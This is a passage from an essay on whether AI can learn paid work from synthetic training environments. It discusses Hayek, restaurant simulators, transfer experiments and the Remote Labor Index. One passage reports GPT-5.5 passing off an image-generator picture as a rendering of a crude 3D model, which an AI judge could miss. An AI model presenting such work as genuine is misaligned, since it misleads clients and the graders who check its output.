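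Hayek was more concerned with knowledge. His best-known example is tin. If a mine closes, or someone finds a valuable new use for the metal, its price rises and manufacturers around the world use less. Hardly any of them need to know why. The price sums up information that no single person has, in a form that every manufacturer can act on.

In the tin example, somebody already knows that the mine has closed. In the 1968 lecture, Hayek goes further and describes competition as a way of discovering facts that would otherwise remain unknown or unused, including which goods are scarce and even which things count as goods. He says there would be no reason to hold the contest if anyone could predict the outcome. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) separates two of Hayek's ideas, that markets make use of scattered knowledge and that they create new knowledge as firms compete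 to innovate. Reed's argument depends on the second idea, because a lab might be able to buy scattered knowledge but not a record of a choice that nobody has made.

### Why an AI company is not a planning board

Hayek and Mises argued against replacing the market, but an AI company doesn't have to replace it. It can look up the price of tin, the rent on a shop or the wage of a cook. Mises noted that state-owned firms could still make economic calculations as long as a market economy surrounded them, because they could use its prices, and a company training a model to run a business is in much the same position.

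The model's job is also far smaller than the planner's, because it has to run one restaurant rather than coordinate everybody. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who knows the local facts and gets the rest from prices. An AI manager could be on the spot too. Hayek's argument is about where people should make decisions, and it doesn't show that a decision-maker must have learned the trade there. But he did stress how much of their working lives people spend learning particular jobs after their training, which gives Reed some support.

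People also enter markets without the data that Reed considers essential. People who open a restaurant have no data on how the neighbourhood will respond to it. They start with general skills and a plan, then change the plan as they see what happens. Some fail, but others succeed without having seen the customers' choices in advance. But they have also lived among people for decades and have probably eaten in hundreds of restaurants.

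Reed illustrates the danger with Twilight Imperium, a board game that lasts about twelve hours. He plays rarely and spends weeks preparing a strategy, which is useless within about five minutes. He expects the same to happen to an AI that has improved itself in a data centre when it encounters the real world. But his opponents can't foresee the game either, and one of them wins. The example shows that a detailed plan is worth little, but it leaves open whether an AI could practise adapting. Reed doubts that it could, because its makers would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. Forethought replies that the makers would have some real tasks to check against.

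We can't determine from the economic theory how much a simulator would miss. Hayek conceded that nobody can measure how well competition uncovers facts in the cases that matter, since this would require knowing the facts already. His argument gives a reason to expect a simulated market to leave something out, but not to think that the missing part is large enough to ruin the training.

### Opening a restaurant

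Reed credits Scott Alexander with the idea that AI developers will eventually have to replace artificial tests with real deployment. The only useful "RestaurantBench", on this view, is an actual restaurant. Suppose a lab wants to train a model to open one on a particular street. Its simulator could include some of what matters:

| What the makers could know | What they could estimate | What only customers and rivals reveal |
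|---|---|---|
| Rent, wages and ingredient prices | How many people pass the door at each hour | Whether those people want this food from this kitchen |
| Food-safety rules and cooking times | What diners on similar streets spend | Whether they come back after the first visit |
| Menus and prices at nearby restaurants | How far sales usually fall when prices rise | How the café next door responds |

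The left-hand column is enough to calculate how many diners a restaurant needs to break even. If rent, wages and other fixed costs come to $60,000 a month, and the average diner spends $30, of which $9 pays for ingredients, each diner contributes $21 toward these costs. The restaurant then needs about 2,860 diners a month, or 95 a day.

Whether 95 people will come belongs in the other two columns. The makers might estimate 110 a day from records of similar restaurants, with a standard deviation of 30. The chance of breaking even would then be about 70 per cent. More records could narrow the range, but the makers can't learn from them how people on this street will respond to a restaurant that isn't there yet.

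A simulator could be useful for training without predicting this one street correctly. It could create thousands of streets, with demand anywhere from 40 to 200 diners a day, and hide each street's figure from the model. The model would have to notice the empty tables in the first week, work out whether the problem was the food, the price or the opening hours, and act before the money ran out. In the interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt proposed this general kind of training, with many different environments where the AI has limited resources, has to learn as it goes, and can end up much worse off after a mistake. He said the environments used to train Mythos probably look very different from the work people give it.

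The simulated customers still have to behave enough like real ones. If they always respond to a discount by returning later at full price, the model will learn to give discounts, and it could bankrupt a real restaurant whose customers come only for the offer. The makers can vary this behaviour from street to street, as they vary demand, but only in ways they think of. If locals avoid the building because the previous tenant gave people food poisoning, and nothing similar happened in the simulator, the model has to work out the reason from general knowledge. How often models manage this has to be measured, because economic theory can't settle it.

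### Undertakings that nobody can replay

A task can be easy to check and still be unsuitable for practice. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Grant Sanderson*, an interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel argued that a task must also be "grindable". For example, it is easy to check whether a model has ordered the right package. But a lab can't send a thousand copies of the model through Amazon's real checkout at once, because the site would block them, so it has to build an imitation of the site first.

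Coding is easy to practice repeatedly because every attempt can start from an identical copy of the project. Any difference in the results must then come from what the model did. Attempts to start a business or trade in a market begin on different days under different conditions, so it is much harder to tell which decisions caused the results.

Suppose a better-trained AI manager adds $10,000 to a restaurant's yearly profit, while profits at similar restaurants vary with a standard deviation of $60,000 for reasons unrelated to the manager. For the gain to be twice the standard error of the comparison, the lab would need about 290 restaurants under the old manager and another 290 under the new one, all for a year. In a simulator, both managers could face the same street, weather and customers, so the comparison might take a few runs.

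Real customers and voters may be the right judges, as Reed argues, but each of their verdicts comes slowly and depends heavily on luck. A restaurant chain could get clearer results on smaller questions, for example by trying two menus on alternate days, but it couldn't test the decision to found the chain this way.

Negotiation is also hard to simulate because a record of past trade talks shows what each side offered and accepted, but not how the other side would have answered a different offer. A simulator has to generate that answer itself. In August, before he changed his mind about AI research, Dwarkesh Patel argued to Greenblatt that nobody can put such work in a container, and that an AI company would therefore struggle to tell whether its training carried over to it. He added that a bright graduate put in charge of negotiating a deal with Iran wouldn't know what to do.

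Greenblatt replied that someone good at picking up new fields, with time to practise and talk to experts, would do a pretty good job. He considers most fields fairly shallow. He also suggested testing a model on unfamiliar real tasks that last a few days. A model that does well on these may also do well on longer ones, though he acknowledged that this would vary.

Other writers are less confident about long tasks. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology says that benchmarks are effectively impossible for some very long tasks, partly because of cost, and recommends "open-world evaluations" instead. *Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues that a shortage of data on projects lasting months could delay advanced AI by years or decades.

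Builders can still turn many parts of a long project into separate tasks. A model can practise reading a lease, planning a rota or renegotiating with a supplier, each in its own environment. These separate tasks don't let it practise judging whether a choice made in the first month will look wise in the third year. A simulated business could give it that practice, but the simulator's makers would have to decide how the choice turned out.

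Greenblatt also questioned whether AI needs these skills to transform the world. He argued that if AI became extremely good at designing chips, factories and robots, its skill at politics would matter much less. Patel compared this to arriving in the eighteenth century with steamships and machine guns but no idea how to influence Parliament. Greenblatt's reply resolves the trade deal example, but not the whole problem. Building a chip factory also takes a long time and a lot of money, and nobody can restart it from a saved copy. Engineers at companies such as TSMC have much of the knowledge needed to run one.

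### When AI changes the work

In a footnote credited to Herbie Bradley, Reed adds that the work may change as AI enters the economy, which would make earlier data a poor guide to what AI should learn next.

This could happen in two ways at an insurer's claims office. Suppose the office handles 1,000 claims a week, of which 800 are routine and 200 are disputed. Once AI takes over the routine claims, only the disputes remain. The office's old records are still useful, because a fifth of them concern disputes, but a lab that trained on a typical sample of them would spend most of its effort on work that AI already does.

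New kinds of work pose a greater difficulty. For example, customers might use AI to write claims designed to satisfy the insurer's AI. Old records would contain no such claims, so buying more of them wouldn't help. But the lab could have one model write the claims and another assess them, and it would probably find AI claimants easier to simulate than human ones. The responses of angry customers, regulators and courts would probably be harder to simulate.

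Both Austrian economists thought their problem was hard because the economy changes. Mises accepted that an economy in which the same events recurred could in principle do without economic calculation, and Hayek wrote that economic problems arise "always and only in consequence of change". If restaurants and claims offices hardly changed, a lab could buy ten years of their records and train on them indefinitely. But the faster AI changes the work, the sooner those records go out of date.

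However, AI can change a claims office in this way only after someone has deployed it there, and by then its use is producing new data. Bradley's point is therefore a serious problem for a company that hopes to train AI privately for every job before releasing it. For a company whose models are already used across the economy, it is mainly a reason to keep collecting data, and access to that data gives the company an advantage over competitors that lack it.

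### Starting from work that people pay for

Designers of training tasks can use some economic information without deploying anything. Auriel, in *Your Tasks Are Not Grounded in Economic Reality*, warns that a designer can make a solid environment, write good rubrics and still train a model that nobody wants. Before building anything, the designer should find out how many people do a job, what their days look like, and which valuable tasks take up their time. Auriel recommends starting with figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that tracks jobs and wages. A start-up that wants to turn its own product into an environment should first make sure the product is stable, because otherwise a rubric will be very hard to write.

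Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) founded Mechanize with a far more ambitious plan to simulate everything that people do at work, including long tasks with no clear measure of success, coordination with colleagues, and interruptions that force a change of priorities. They pointed out that US workers earn about $18 trillion a year. Reed thinks models can get practice at most jobs only through deployment, but the founders of Mechanize planned to create that practice artificially.

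An AI system could follow much of Auriel's advice from inside a data centre, because the Bureau's figures are public. It could multiply the hours people spend on each kind of work by their pay, and build tasks for the kinds with the highest totals. This would help it avoid practising things that nobody needs. But the figures cover only work that people already pay for, and they contain nothing about what makes one marketing campaign better than another.

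The most valuable work is the hardest to grade. Auriel puts negotiation strategy and judgements about legal risk at around $200 an hour, and filling in templates and reformatting documents at around $15. A program can check a completed template, but it may take years to find out that a negotiating strategy was bad. An automated task-maker that keeps only the tasks it can check reliably will therefore drift towards the $15 work, even if it started with a perfect list of economically valuable tasks.

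## How well do skills from artificial tasks carry over to paid work?

An automated task-maker that drifts towards easy office chores might still produce a useful model if the skills learned on those chores carry over to harder jobs. Improvement on tasks that differ from the training tasks is called *transfer*. The amount of transfer can't be predicted from economic theory, but we can measure it in experiments.

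### What a clean test would need

To test how well AI-made bookkeeping tasks prepare a model for real bookkeeping, a lab could train one copy of the model only on those tasks and another only on records of real bookkeeping jobs and clients' reactions to them. A third copy would get no extra training. All three would then do the same new jobs for paying clients, who wouldn't know which copy did the work.

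Let *B* be the share of jobs that clients accept from the untrained copy, *S* the share from the copy trained on synthetic tasks, and *R* the share from the copy trained on real work. Then

*transfer ratio = (S − B) / (R − B)*.

If the three shares are 20, 30 and 40 per cent, the ratio is 0.5, so the synthetic tasks gave half the benefit of real data. A ratio near 1 would mean a lab loses little by practising inside a data centre, and a ratio near 0 would support Reed's view.

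The lab also has to decide whether to give both trained copies the same number of rollouts or the same budget. Equal rollouts show whether a synthetic task teaches as much as a real one. If the lab wants to know which kind of data to buy, it should equalize the budgets. The copy trained on synthetic tasks could then win even if each task taught it less, because those tasks are so cheap.

The test would also need many jobs. With 240 jobs and acceptance rates near 30 per cent, a gap of about 8 percentage points between two copies is twice its standard error. Giving both copies the same jobs reduces that error somewhat. A company such as Cursor, which already has records of real work, could run a version of this test for coding.

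Two experiments described earlier each contain part of the design. Liu and colleagues trained models of three sizes on either SPADE's self-made games or researchers' environments, with the same number of training steps for every copy. The comparison is well matched, but both sets of environments were artificial, so nothing in it corresponds to *R*, and the test problems weren't paid work.

The Scale-SWE experiment compared training on real bugs with training on planted ones, so it provides a counterpart to *R*. Scores rose from 22 per cent before training to 54.6 after training on planted bugs, and to 54.8 or 64 after training on real ones, depending on the collection. The transfer ratio, which is the gain from planted bugs divided by the gain from real ones, is therefore 0.99 or 0.78. This is encouraging for synthetic tasks, but fixing a planted bug is almost the same job as fixing a real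 one. The collections also differed in variety, and the fixes only had to pass tests.

### Gains shrink with distance

SPADE's results show what happens as the test moves further from the practice. These are the gains of its 30-billion-parameter model:

| Practised on | Tested on | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-made games | Generated puzzles (average of four tests) | 13.2 |
| Self-made games | Advanced science questions | 5.4 |
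| Self-made games | Programming | 4.1 |
| Self-made games | Competition mathematics (average of two tests) | 1.1 |
| Self-made software tools | ACEBench-Agent, which closely resembles the practice | 13.9 |
| Self-made software tools | BFCL V4, conversations that need several tool calls | 5.7 |
| Self-made software tools | τ²-Bench, customer service | 3.6 |

All the game figures are somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues chose the saved version of each model with the highest average score on these same tests.

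Some of the gains on tasks further from the training tasks may come from direct practice rather than transfer. SPADE's model probably got better at programming because it was trained to write its own games in Python. In the three runs that trained it to both write and play games, its programming score rose from 43.2 to between 45.7 and 47.3. When Liu and colleagues trained it only to play games written by GPT-5.5, the score fell to 42.6.

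The science gain has a similar weakness, since it fell from 5.4 points to 1.4 when SPADE's designer had no documents to read. Human writing about science may have helped more than the games did. But these are single runs that differ in more than one way, so it isn't certain which mattered more.

*Agent-World* shows the same pattern with programmed environments. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 26.2 to 54.6 per cent on τ²-Bench, which uses the same kind of databases and tools as the model's training. It rose only from 25.6 to 30.5 on Claw-Eval, which tests everyday assistant work and is closer to a real job. Both gains include what the model learned by imitating a stronger one.

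Training in artificial environments can also make a model worse at other things. The same model fell from 90.2 to 83.3 per cent on BFCL's simplest section, which tests single tool calls. EnvScaler-8B, trained in another project's synthetic environments, did worse than its base model on two tests of software and command-line work. A lab that measured only the skills it was training would miss such losses.

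### More environments, and some real data

If each environment teaches a narrow skill, training on a variety of them might make up for it. *Agent-World*'s average score rose as the number of environments grew, but about half of the rise came from web search, one of the four test areas, where the score went from 7 to 47 per cent. The other three rose by about 13 points on average. Every increase in the number of environments also added variety, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Li and colleagues list the relationship between environments and the abilities they produce among the field's open questions.

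Labs can combine synthetic and real data. In his Dwarkesh interview, Greenblatt said that labs probably bridge the gap between training tasks and actual use with a mixture of transfer and a small amount of data focused on the real world. SPADE does this to a limited extent, since its documents were written by people but aren't records of anyone's work. A better experiment would fix the number of rollouts and vary the share that comes from real jobs. If performance rose steeply as that share reached a few per cent and then levelled off, a lab could generate most of its training tasks and buy only a small amount of real data.

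### Real freelance projects

Research on transfer mostly uses benchmarks, but *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from paid work. Its 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, include architectural plans, product designs, animations, video games and data analysis. Each project has the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed, and the finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200, and a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

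An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with detailed rubrics, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. Any lab that trains on rubrics for this kind of work has the same problem.

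The judges agreed with one another more than 94 per cent of the time, but this is less reassuring because they rejected nearly every project. Two judges who each accepted 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree about 95 per cent of the time.

The highest rate in October 2025 was 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives later results. The Center developed the index with the data company Scale AI, and Scale Labs lists the same scores for Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5.

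| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent in October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% | 99 |

The best system went from 6 acceptable projects to 99 in 13 months. Much of these models' training, whatever it included, evidently carries over to commissions from clients who had no part in it.

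But the 41.3 per cent figure covers only some kinds of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out physical work, projects that involve talking to a client, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's position in search results. Reed and Patel expect AI to struggle most with jobs that depend on other people or on slow feedback, so the index provides little evidence about the jobs they consider hardest for AI. The index also omits some work that suits AI well, such as back-end programming, which was excluded because judges couldn't easily inspect it on the evaluation website.

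According to the Center for AI Safety, AI models are no less likely to succeed at projects that take human professionals longer. Models finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled musician does quickly. Success seems to depend more on the kind of work than on its length. However, making an animation for 100 hours is very different from running a business for 100 hours, because customers don't react partway through the animation work.

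### Why a lab can't easily automate this test

Human judging is slow, so the Center built an AI judge that opens and inspects both pieces of work. The Center tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent, so at most about a third of its acceptances matched human verdicts. If a lab used this judge as a grader, training would reinforce about two bad projects for every good one.

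One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such mistakes can happen. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that wasn't based on the model. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shapes to catch this, and AI agents are still weak at operating that kind of software.

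The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order. A lab could therefore use a similar judge to tell which of two training methods works better, though the judge might badly misestimate the size of the difference. This partly answers Reed, who doubts that an AI confined to a data centre could tell whether it was improving. But the Center could tune the judge only because people had already graded hundreds of projects.

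### Practice or transfer?

The index shows that models improved at freelance work, but not why. Part of the rise comes from better tools. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI to criticise its work. Fable 5 could spend $150 per project, and the other models $50. The older scores come from simpler setups.

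The models' training matters more for this question, and the companies keep it secret. Fable 5.2 completed more than twice as many projects as Fable 5.1. Anthropic also calls it the company's best model for designing objects, and lists 3D worlds, animations and videos with sound among the things it can make. The index contains a lot of work of this kind. Three different histories would fit these facts:

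- Anthropic trained the model mainly on coding and research, and the improvement carried over to design.
- Anthropic had AI generate thousands of design tasks, and practice on those carried over to real commissions.
- Anthropic bought design tasks from human experts, or learned from customers' design work.

The first two would be very encouraging for the prospect of AI generating its own training tasks. The last would suggest that progress still depends on people. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private, which stops labs from training on the answers to those projects, but labs can still train on the same kinds of work.

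### Two readings of uneven ability

Greenblatt and Reed both start from the fact that models are much better at some things than others, but they disagree about what usually happens in training.

Greenblatt sees a mismatch between Mythos's training tasks and its actual use, yet he says it is hard to name any skill, even a hard-to-check one such as essay writing, that didn't improve a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos. This suggests that skills carry over, because if models learned only what they practised, Mythos should be poor at most real work. He doesn't say that Mythos writes as well as the best people or that transfer is equal everywhere, and he expects AI to remain best at the skills it can practise directly.

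Reed sees training on scored tasks as a long series of separate fixes. He cites Mechanize, which says that one of its engineers spends about a week building an environment around a single failure seen in a leading model. He also quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that larger models used to bring many new abilities at once but "now we put in the work to unlock each one". Reed argues that if skills from this training carried over widely to other tasks, AI companies should have shown it by now, after more than a year of heavy investment.

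Both arguments are weaker than they first appear. Greenblatt's comparison covers a period in which models also grew larger and were trained on better text and on people's ratings of their answers. Any of these changes could have improved the models' essays without unrelated practice tasks. Reed's evidence shows how companies build environments, but not how much training in one environment improves other skills. Even if skills transferred well, a company would still pay for direct practice at a valuable skill, because direct practice would work better. Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish experiments that reveal their training methods.

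Anthropic's figures for its recent models fit both readings. Fable 5.2 beat Fable 5.1 on every test for which Anthropic lists both, as Greenblatt would expect, but the gains varied enormously. Its score rose from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent in simulated robotics, but only from 61.5 to 66.1 on one test of office work. Being good at one kind of computer work also evidently doesn't guarantee being good at another. Opus 5.5 did slightly better than Fable 5.2 on the same office test when judges compared their work directly, but it completed only about half as many freelance projects.

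Testing a skill that no company has trained on would better distinguish the two views. Suppose a lab chose 20 kinds of freelance work, built environments for ten of them at random, and trained a model on those ten. Greenblatt would be right about transfer if the model improved nearly as much on the other ten, and Reed would be right if it barely improved on them. SPADE's results suggest something in between, with large gains on similar work and small gains on less similar work, though its models were far smaller than those Greenblatt and Reed are arguing about.

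### What Cotra and Narayanan agreed to look for

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan looked for observations that would distinguish their views. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop, because AI has to learn to handle unusual cases and much of that learning must happen in real organisations doing real tasks. Cotra worried that companies might get round this limit by training on games, code, simulations and their own internal work, then release a system already flexible enough for almost any job.

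Cotra suggested testing the two views by checking whether skills learned from easily collected data transfer to messy real tasks. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer from games, or truly convincing simulations, would be evidence against the speed limit. He added that the consequences of mistakes matter as well as the supply of data. A shopping agent that orders the wrong thing wastes money, whereas a poor report from a research assistant wastes some time.

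He also said the most convincing experiment would be to develop a real-world skill mostly in a lab, such as planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. He would see it as "a big shift" if, within a year or two, a general assistant could send emails and book flights reliably enough for him to want to use it. An agent that did such work reliably but was too slow and expensive to sell would also count, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

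The freelance results since then partly support Cotra's view. Models have become able to finish a large share of self-contained commissions much sooner than would be expected if they learned slowly, job by job. However, the index leaves out conversations with clients, which two of Narayanan's examples depend on. Judges also reviewed the work before it could do any harm, so the index doesn't test his point about harmful mistakes.

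Cotra also asked whether Narayanan would change his mind if AI companies gave their own systems authority over teams, purchases and large sums of money. He said that would be very strong evidence. METR's study of Anthropic and the company's own estimates now give outsiders a little more information about this. They show AI doing a lot of work at Anthropic, mostly of the kind it has been trained on most, but they don't show it running the rest of the business.

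Researchers still face the main obstacle Cotra described. They can't measure transfer without knowing what a model trained on, and companies don't publish that. Even a personal assistant that met Narayanan's standard wouldn't show whether skills from artificial tasks carry over, because its developer might have trained it on thousands of real users' errands.

Cotra suggested that even partial transfer could greatly reduce the number of real-world examples a model needs. After ten million practice attempts at video games, she said, a model might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million. Her numbers illustrate what AI companies seem to hope for and are not measurements. At $2,000 per example, the top of the usual price range for a training task, the reduction would lower the cost from $20 billion to $20 million, which a lab could afford for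 hundreds of occupations.

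## Would a faster learner need these environments at all?

Cotra's 10,000 examples would still be far more than a person needs. A new claims assessor can start doing useful work after a few hundred files and some advice from colleagues. Forethought's main answer to the worry about data is that automated researchers could find a learning method at least as efficient as a person's. They then wouldn't have to simulate every insurer's office or courtroom in advance, because their AI could learn each job much as a new employee does.

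Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed out that labs pay a chain of suppliers for environments that teach models how to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If a human-like learner is close, he wrote, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed". He was confused by people who expected advanced AI soon and were also enthusiastic about this kind of training. But the two beliefs are compatible if labs will use the environments to build the learner.

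### Trained networks and learning algorithms

Evidence that models transfer skills poorly is mostly evidence about trained networks. A trained network is the set of numbers that training produces, while a learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts those numbers. Forethought argues that networks transfer badly and learning algorithms transfer well, and gives three examples:

- A network that AlphaZero trained on chess can't play Go. The same procedure, started afresh on Go, produces a network that can.
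- A Transformer trained on text can't label pictures, but the same design also works for images, sound and controlling robots.
- A physicist can't walk into a hospital and practise medicine, but the ability to learn that produced the physicist could have produced a doctor. It evolved among hunters on the savanna, and nothing in that process prepared it for string theory.

Patel also points to reasoning models, which developers first got working on school mathematics and simple coding problems and which then proved useful in many other fields.

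These examples show that a learning algorithm can work in a new field, but most of them say little about how much data it needs there. AlphaZero had to play millions of games of Go however well it had learned chess, and it could play them only because a computer can simulate Go perfectly. Of the three, only human learning is both general and efficient. Even that example is a little flattering, because jobs developed around what people can learn, and work that nobody could pick up never became an occupation. (AI would have to learn those same jobs, so a method like ours would still be good enough.)

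An efficient learner also has to make assumptions. In software, a command that works once will usually work again, so a learner developed on code might do well by drawing firm conclusions from one trial. But if half of a restaurant's customers come back after a discount, a learner with that habit would conclude from the first customer that discounts always work or never do.

Forethought accepts that poor transfer is a strong reason to doubt that the network produced by an intelligence explosion could immediately replace every worker. It claims only that the AI could then learn the work quickly.

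### Four routes to a faster learner

The most direct route to a faster learner is a better algorithm for training models from scratch. Human brains show that efficient learning is possible, and an intelligence explosion would compress many years of research into one. But it isn't clear how much language models have improved at learning efficiently from data, and Forethought is unsure whether this route alone would reach the human level.

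Another is *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from what it has read and done in the current session, without any change to its parameters. A language model given three examples of an unfamiliar date format can usually convert a fourth date. Forethought considers this much more efficient than training from scratch, but thinks models will need *neuralese* to learn a whole job this way. A model using neuralese would keep its notes as numerical states instead of words, which could let it form new concepts as it worked.

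Labs could also use synthetic data to get more out of a small amount of real experience. A model that has seen 200 insurance claims could write 20,000 variations and practise on those. One of Forethought's examples is EfficientZero, which learned each Atari game from about two hours of play, partly by planning with its own learned model of the game. A learner of this kind would still depend on self-made environments, but it would build them after seeing the job, when it had real claims to copy and real decisions to check them against.

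Lastly, if the present approach to AI reaches a limit, a company could have a huge number of AIs look for another. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the start-up Baseten, expressed doubts about this in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), where he was one of three guests asked what might hold AI back. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese news report on the conversation by 张, O'Neill distinguished automated research, which has a measurable goal, from the open-ended science behind a change of paradigm, where nobody can specify the goal in advance. His example was the move from DeepMind's attempt to reach intelligence through games to Alec Radford's decision to predict the next word in large amounts of text. AI might need another change of paradigm and be unable to make it.

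Sample efficiency, though, is a fairly easy goal to specify. A lab can reward any method that reaches the same scores from fewer examples, without knowing what it will look like. O'Neill's doubt is more serious if the successful method performs poorly at first, as many new approaches do, because a search that rewards quick gains would discard it.

### Developing on some tasks and testing on others

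A lab also needs to know whether a method that learns digital tasks quickly will learn real jobs quickly. Forethought suggests this procedure:

1. Develop a learning method on a limited set of digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics.
2. Test how well it learns very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or a convoluted government IT system, along with a few real-world tasks.
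3. Revise the method and repeat until it transfers well.

Human learning evolved before accounting software existed. An AI company could test its AIs' learning on such software directly, so it would start with a large advantage over evolution. It could also have AIs design virtual tasks that resemble real ones, using the internet, paid experts and its customers' experience.

Repeated testing can mislead the lab, however. Suppose it compares 1,000 equally good methods, and luck shifts each test score with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top scorer will look about 10 points better than it is. The lab can guard against this by testing that method again on fresh tasks, which AI task-makers could supply in large numbers.

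New tasks won't expose a weakness that none of them tests. Digital tasks tend to give immediate feedback, keep complete records and allow a restart. A lab can remove some of these conveniences by delaying the scores, deleting the records and forbidding restarts. It is harder to invent a colleague who withholds information for a reason the task-maker never considered. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra and another of Patel's guests, was asked what would most likely explain the absence of an explosion by 2036. According to 张, he thought AI might excel on every benchmark and still fail to cross a persistent gap between simulation and reality.

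AIs seem likely to make some progress on unfamiliar digital tasks soon. Patel reports that Erdil, who doubts that an explosion is near, expects AIs to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online games shop, by next year. This would be good evidence of a faster learner only if the AIs needed about as many hours of play as people do, because an AI that first practised for a million hours would be learning in the old way.

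### Learning the job in place

Greenblatt proposes a less exotic version of the same idea. He would train a model in many environments where it has to learn as it goes, then send it to a workplace it has never seen. In his example from the Dwarkesh interview, the model would arrive at TSMC without much stored knowledge of how to be an engineer there, and would learn the job through something like a scaled-up form of in-context learning.

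For instance, an AI could invent a machine that etches chips, with three dials and a hidden formula that determines how many chips work. The model gets 200 batches to experiment with, and the grader scores only the last 20. Each new version of the machine has a different formula, so remembering the old one doesn't help. Training rewards habits that help the model learn, such as changing one dial at a time, repeating a surprising result and keeping good notes.

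An environment that teaches etching has to be accurate about etching, but if the aim is to teach learning, the invented machine's formula doesn't have to match any real machine. This removes much of the need for economic grounding, although the environment still has to present the kinds of difficulty found in real work. The AI that invented the machine can calculate the correct settings itself. Difficulties caused by other people are harder to invent convincingly, but a model that had learned to question its first impressions might cope with them better than one that had memorised a simulated office.

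Forethought's distinction gives this plan less support than it seems to. AlphaZero's algorithm is a program that researchers can run again on another game. In-context learning is a skill stored inside a trained network, so it may weaken on work less like the network's training, as the gains from SPADE's games did. SPADE didn't train its model to learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, so its results don't show how quickly that skill would weaken.

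Greenblatt's best evidence comes from programming. He thinks newer models can match a person with a few weeks' experience of a large program, while Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet could match only about a day's experience. These estimates are impressions rather than measurements. If "a few weeks" means 15 working days, models would need a further thirtyfold improvement to match someone who has spent two years, or about 500 working days, on the program.

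The training could also be expensive. A rollout that includes several days of learning might use 10 million tokens. At Mechanize's assumed price of $15 per million tokens, one rollout would cost $150 and 64 would cost $9,600. Labs could afford this for some environments, but training on a "huge number" of them would use a lot of the computing power that automated researchers need for experiments.

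The model then has to keep what it learns. Knowledge kept in the session has to fit there along with everything else, while training it into the network may weaken other abilities. 张 reports O'Neill as saying that models begin to lose general skills after a few hundred small updates for one company or task. Updates from reinforcement learning preserve those skills better because they change the network less, but for the same reason they add little new knowledge. A separate copy for each employer would limit the damage, since a copy doing a TSMC engineer's work doesn't need to write good poetry, but the copies couldn't pool their knowledge as easily. This is one of the problems automated researchers would have to solve, and they might well do so.

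Greenblatt doesn't expect the learning to take long once automated AI researchers exist. His median forecasts are about 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and about 2033 for an AI that beats people at every job, but if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect such an AI within roughly a year.

### What efficiency can't supply

Reed's objection that no learner can learn from data that doesn't exist applies differently to an AI that learns on the job, because it produces the missing data by acting. It offers the menu, sees who comes, and then changes the menu.

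A faster learner still can't learn faster than the evidence arrives. Suppose a restaurant manager wants to know whether a discount brings customers back 50 or 60 per cent of the time. With 100 customers, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the difference is only two standard errors. A brilliant manager with no other evidence needs about as many customers as an ordinary one. A thousand copies of the learner, each in a different restaurant, could collect the evidence in a day if the restaurants are similar and the result shows up within a day. When the result takes five years to appear, as with some medical treatments, extra copies don't shorten the wait.

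Reed's point therefore describes a limit on the speed of some kinds of learning, and human workers face it too. It counts against the idea that an AI could be excellent at everything before it is deployed. It counts much less against the claim that an AI could soon match the people who do these jobs, because they also learned from limited and noisy experience.

His other objection is that developers can't judge a learning method without a varied set of real problems. That would be a serious difficulty for a data centre with no outside contact, but AI companies also hire people, sell products, negotiate leases and deal with regulators. They could try the learner on those jobs and on their customers' work. They might not need many jobs, because a method that fails at one in ten has only a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30 in a random sample. But an AI company's own jobs aren't a random sample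 of the economy, so it would need outside volunteers for a fair test, and each trial would take as long as the job takes to learn.

### A thousand people for four months

Forethought also estimates how quickly the world could collect data on ordinary jobs if everyone cooperated. For each job, 1,000 people would record their screens and wear cameras on their heads for four months:

*1,000 people × 4/12 of a year ≈ 333 years of experience*.

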